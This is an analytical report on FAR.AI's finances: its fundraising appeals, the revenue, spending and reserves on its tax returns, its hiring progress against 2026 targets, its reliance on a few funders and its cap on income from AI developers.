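### The appeals

In *What's New at FAR.AI*, the 2023 overview, FAR.AI described its funding needs in terms of staff, without saying how much money it needed. It had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff, five of them technical. With the money it had secured, it "would be comfortable" adding one or two technical staff over the next 12 months, but it wanted to add up to five.

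The appeal in the *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* was vaguer. Gleave asked readers for a year-end donation to help expand research and programmes, but did not specify an amount or a number of hires.

FAR.AI described its funding needs most specifically in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. It had just raised over $30 million and planned to double its team within 18 months, but could still use up to $4 million more a year. The extra money would pay for work that its existing donors did not cover: red-teaming and CBRN defences, research on persuasion, and technical governance, which develops ways to check and enforce rules for AI. In *From Discovery to Deployment*, published in January 2026, FAR.AI gave no figure and instead asked for introductions to funders outside the AI safety field.

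### Income, spending and reserves

American nonprofits report their income, spending and assets each year on Form 990, a public tax return. The form separates restricted funds, which a nonprofit may spend only on the purpose or in the period the donor set, from money it can use as it likes. Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes. The figures below come from FAR.AI's return for 2024, as reproduced by Siviq, a website about nonprofit finances.

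| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $8.1 million | $24.3 million |
| Spending | $2.8 million | $8.6 million |
| Surplus | $5.3 million | $15.7 million |
| Unrestricted net assets at year end | $5.3 million | $7.7 million |
| Restricted net assets at year end | $1.4 million | $14.8 million |
| Months of that year's spending covered by unrestricted net assets | 23 | 11 |

In 2024 FAR.AI spent $2.96 million on research, $1.96 million on events, $1.46 million on grants to others, $1.14 million on FAR.Labs and $1.09 million on management. Research, the subject of most of its newsletter items, accounted for about a third of its spending.

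The grants were a new programme that the 2024 newsletter didn't mention. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page lists four recipients, three at American universities and one, Florian Tramèr, at ETH Zurich. The return shows that the whole $1.46 million went to Europe, so it was probably all for Tramèr's project, and the American grants probably came later.

The return for 2025 would show how much of the $30 million FAR.AI has recorded as income and how fast it is spending. With the usual extension, the return was due in mid-November 2026. *We are committed to transparency* links only to the returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024.

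### Whether the surpluses fit the stated gaps

Judging by its accounts, FAR.AI could probably have afforded all five technical staff it wanted in December 2023. In 2024 it paid a research scientist and a research engineer a little over $140,000 each, including benefits. If each hire had cost $300,000 a year, to allow for computing, taxes and support, five hires would have raised annual spending from $2.8 million to $4.3 million. FAR.AI's unrestricted money would then have lasted about 15 months with no new income, or about 19 months with only two hires.

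The gap in 2023 therefore depended mostly on how large a reserve FAR.AI wanted. It had reason to be careful, since good researchers may not accept a job with only a year's funding. Some of the year's income may also have arrived after FAR.AI wrote the appeal. Restricted gifts explain little of the gap, because they made up only $1.4 million of FAR.AI's $6.8 million in net assets.

Growth explains more, because FAR.AI's spending tripled in 2024, and at the new rate the unrestricted $5.3 million would have lasted only about seven months. This comparison makes its finances look tighter than they were, since FAR.AI could expand partly because new gifts came in, and some of those gifts paid directly for the new spending. Not counting the grants to others, which had their own funding, the reserve would have covered nine months of spending.

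In 2024, by contrast, growth in restricted net assets accounted for $13.4 million, or 85%, of the surplus. The main reason appears to be a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for FAR.AI's grantmaking. If FAR.AI recorded the whole grant in 2024 and paid out $1.46 million, it had about $10.5 million left that it could spend only on grants.

Funders' tax filings support this reading. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which lists grants from those filings, shows $8.2 million in grants to FAR.AI for 2024, while FAR.AI reported $23.3 million in contributions. The list also shows a $14.4 million payment from National Philanthropic Trust, dated 2025, which would account for most of the difference. FAR.AI probably counted it in 2024 and the Trust in a different accounting year. The payment is also close to the total of the $12 million grant and another $2.4 million grant that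 Open Philanthropy recommended in 2024 for outside researchers mentored by Ethan Perez, one of FAR.AI's founders.

Multi-year grants also distort the annual figures. American nonprofits generally record an unconditional grant as income when the donor promises it, even if they will spend the money over several years. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* describes a two-year, $1.8 million grant for events, awarded in April 2024, and mentions a three-year, $1.7 million grant for FAR.Labs. Such grants make income look high in one year and low in the following years. They also help explain why FAR.AI was waiting for $3.1 million in payments at the end of 2024, compared with $0.2 million a year earlier.

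Funders can also reduce a grant after promising it. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* lists what appears to be the Perez grant at $680,000, with the amount updated in September 2025. If it is the same grant, up to $1.7 million that FAR.AI may already have recorded as income was no longer available.

FAR.AI's 2024 accounts include a sponsored project, evidently the Safe AI Forum, whose director was among FAR.AI's six best-paid staff. The return doesn't separate the project's money from the rest. The Forum presumably took its remaining funds with it when it became independent in 2025, so some of FAR.AI's reserves at the end of 2024 may not have been available for its own work.

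After these deductions, FAR.AI had $7.7 million in unrestricted net assets, a healthy reserve. It had $19.4 million in savings and short-term investments when, or shortly after, it asked newsletter readers for year-end donations. An unrestricted gift could still have been useful, because FAR.AI couldn't use the grantmaking money to pay its own researchers. But readers couldn't judge this from the newsletter, which included neither a funding gap nor any account of FAR.AI's finances.

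### The $30 million

FAR.AI described the money it raised in 2025 as "funding commitments" in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, but didn't say how many years they cover or how much of the money is restricted. At the 2024 rate of spending, $30 million would last about three and a half years. If spending doubled along with the team, it would last about 21 months. A gap of up to $4 million a year is therefore plausible, but it is the difference in cost between slower and faster growth. FAR.AI had enough money to continue its existing work.

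The two accounts of the $30 million also differ on what it pays for. In autumn 2025, FAR.AI listed technical governance among the areas its donors did not cover. In January, it said the funding would allow it to launch a technical governance division. New commitments between the two accounts may have covered this area. The January list of main supporters adds the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a think tank at Georgetown University) and the AI Safety Fund (which the Frontier Model Forum supports). But FAR.AI gave the total as "over $30 million" both times and didn't explain the change.

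### Hiring and the plans for 2026

FAR.AI had 15 researchers in January 2026, compared with five technical staff at the end of 2023. Much of the growth probably came in 2025, when its newsletters announced seven technical hires. The second-quarter newsletter, *FAR.AI 2025 Q2* (2025), announced three of them, including Pelrine.

In its January announcement, FAR.AI set a target of more than 30 researchers "over the next year", a tighter deadline than the 18 months it had given in the autumn. Its staff page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, listed 20 technical staff in summer 2026. They included a project manager and a policy researcher, so the number of researchers as counted in January may have been lower. At best, FAR.AI had made a third of the planned hires in about half the time. To reach the target, it would have needed at least ten more by January 2027, or by about April under the autumn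 deadline.

The same page listed 43 staff in all, nearly four times as many as in 2023. Technical staff made up slightly under half of the total in both years, so FAR.AI has expanded its events, communications and operations teams about as fast as its research. It has also had three chief operating officers in less than a year. It announced in its January newsletter that Vits Voronkov had succeeded Berzins, but by summer Boston Nyer had the job.

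There is less evidence of the governance division. In summer 2026 the staff page listed one technical policy researcher and no separate governance team. In November the overview page *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* listed a selection of staff, none with a governance title. FAR.AI may have assigned some of its other technical staff to this work, and the European Commission contract involves similar work.

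FAR.AI also planned to support at least 20 fellows a year. The fellowships were to be paid, full-time research posts of three to six months that could lead to permanent jobs. The staff page listed no fellows, but it may leave out people on short contracts. FAR.AI does not appear to have published how many fellows it has taken on.

Some of the year's growth was not in the January plan. In July, FAR.AI announced an office in Singapore, its first outside the United States (*FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*, 2026).

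The most ambitious aim, three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028, is also the hardest to check, because FAR.AI didn't define a breakthrough. It said its research directions could prove as transformative as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training models on people's ratings that helped make chatbots useful. Three advances of that size in two or three years would be extraordinary for any laboratory, but a looser definition could include almost any well-received paper. FAR.AI could make the aim testable by saying in advance what would count, such as a leading developer using one of its methods in a released model.

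### Dependence on a few funders

Grantable lists $31.5 million in grants to FAR.AI for 2022 to 2025. Of that, 81% came from two institutions, National Philanthropic Trust ($14.6 million) and Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($10.8 million). Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to the institution and then recommends where it should go, so the list may not identify who chose FAR.AI.

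Much of the money seems to have come from Open Philanthropy. Its grants for grantmaking, events, FAR.Labs and the Perez projects originally totaled $17.9 million. If FAR.AI recorded all of them in 2024, they made up about three quarters of that year's contributions. Much of this money was for other people's research, so FAR.AI's own research may have depended less on Open Philanthropy than the total suggests.

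In January 2026 FAR.AI presented its support as diverse. Besides the two newcomers, its main supporters were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FAR.AI didn't give the size of each commitment, so one funder could still be providing most of the $30 million. In that month's newsletter, FAR.AI said it was "actively seeking to diversify" its funding, which suggests that it still saw a risk in relying on too few funders.

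### Income from AI developers

FAR.AI charges AI companies for consulting, partly so that donors don't subsidise those companies. The policy in *We are committed to transparency* caps income from for-profit AI developers, or from charities acting on their behalf, at 10% of FAR.AI's annual revenue. FAR.AI keeps the right to publish findings that don't reveal confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It may delay publication to prevent harm, for instance while a developer fixes a flaw, but not to protect a company from its competitors. Confidentiality agreements often prevent it from discussing tests of unreleased models.

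FAR.AI was well within the 10% limit in 2024. It reported $429,000 in earned revenue, less than 2% of the total, and probably not all of that came from AI developers, because FAR.Labs also charges for its space. In 2023, earned revenue was about 4% of the total.

However, a limit based on total revenue loosens in a year with large gifts. Ten percent of FAR.AI's 2024 revenue was $2.4 million, or 28% of its spending that year. The $12 million for grantmaking would by itself have raised the limit by $1.2 million, though FAR.AI was to pass that money on to other researchers. A limit based on FAR.AI's own spending would more closely reflect its dependence on these companies.

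The policy also doesn't specify whether a grant from the AI Safety Fund counts as income from a charity acting for developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, lists FAR.AI in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* as one of 11 recipients sharing just over $5 million, an average of about $460,000 each. Even if it counts, a grant of that size probably wouldn't take FAR.AI over the limit.

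FAR.AI promises in the policy to disclose what share of its revenue comes from consulting for AI companies, but the page doesn't give the share for any year. That share has mattered more since FAR.AI began ranking developers' safeguards in July 2026. By November, its overview page described consulting for developers as one of the main ways it gets its research used.

### Outside assessments

Charity Navigator's *FAR AI, Inc* gives FAR.AI no rating because the evaluator has not received the public data it needs. The lack of a rating isn't a negative judgement, and donors could learn little about the quality of FAR.AI's research from a rating anyway.

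In *Support our mission*, FAR.AI cites endorsements from Coefficient Giving, Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy, which all specialise in choosing where money will do the most good. The first two have also funded FAR.AI, with Founders Pledge giving about $2 million between 2022 and 2024. Their grants are better evidence than testimonials, but the appeal doesn't link to any evaluation that would let other donors follow the reasoning. Open Philanthropy's page on the events grant gives the amount and purpose in one sentence, but doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy chose FAR.AI or what results it expected.

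A funder's past support also doesn't show what another donation would achieve, especially now that FAR.AI has raised $30 million. FAR.AI offers to discuss this privately with prospective donors, but it doesn't state a current funding gap in its public appeal.
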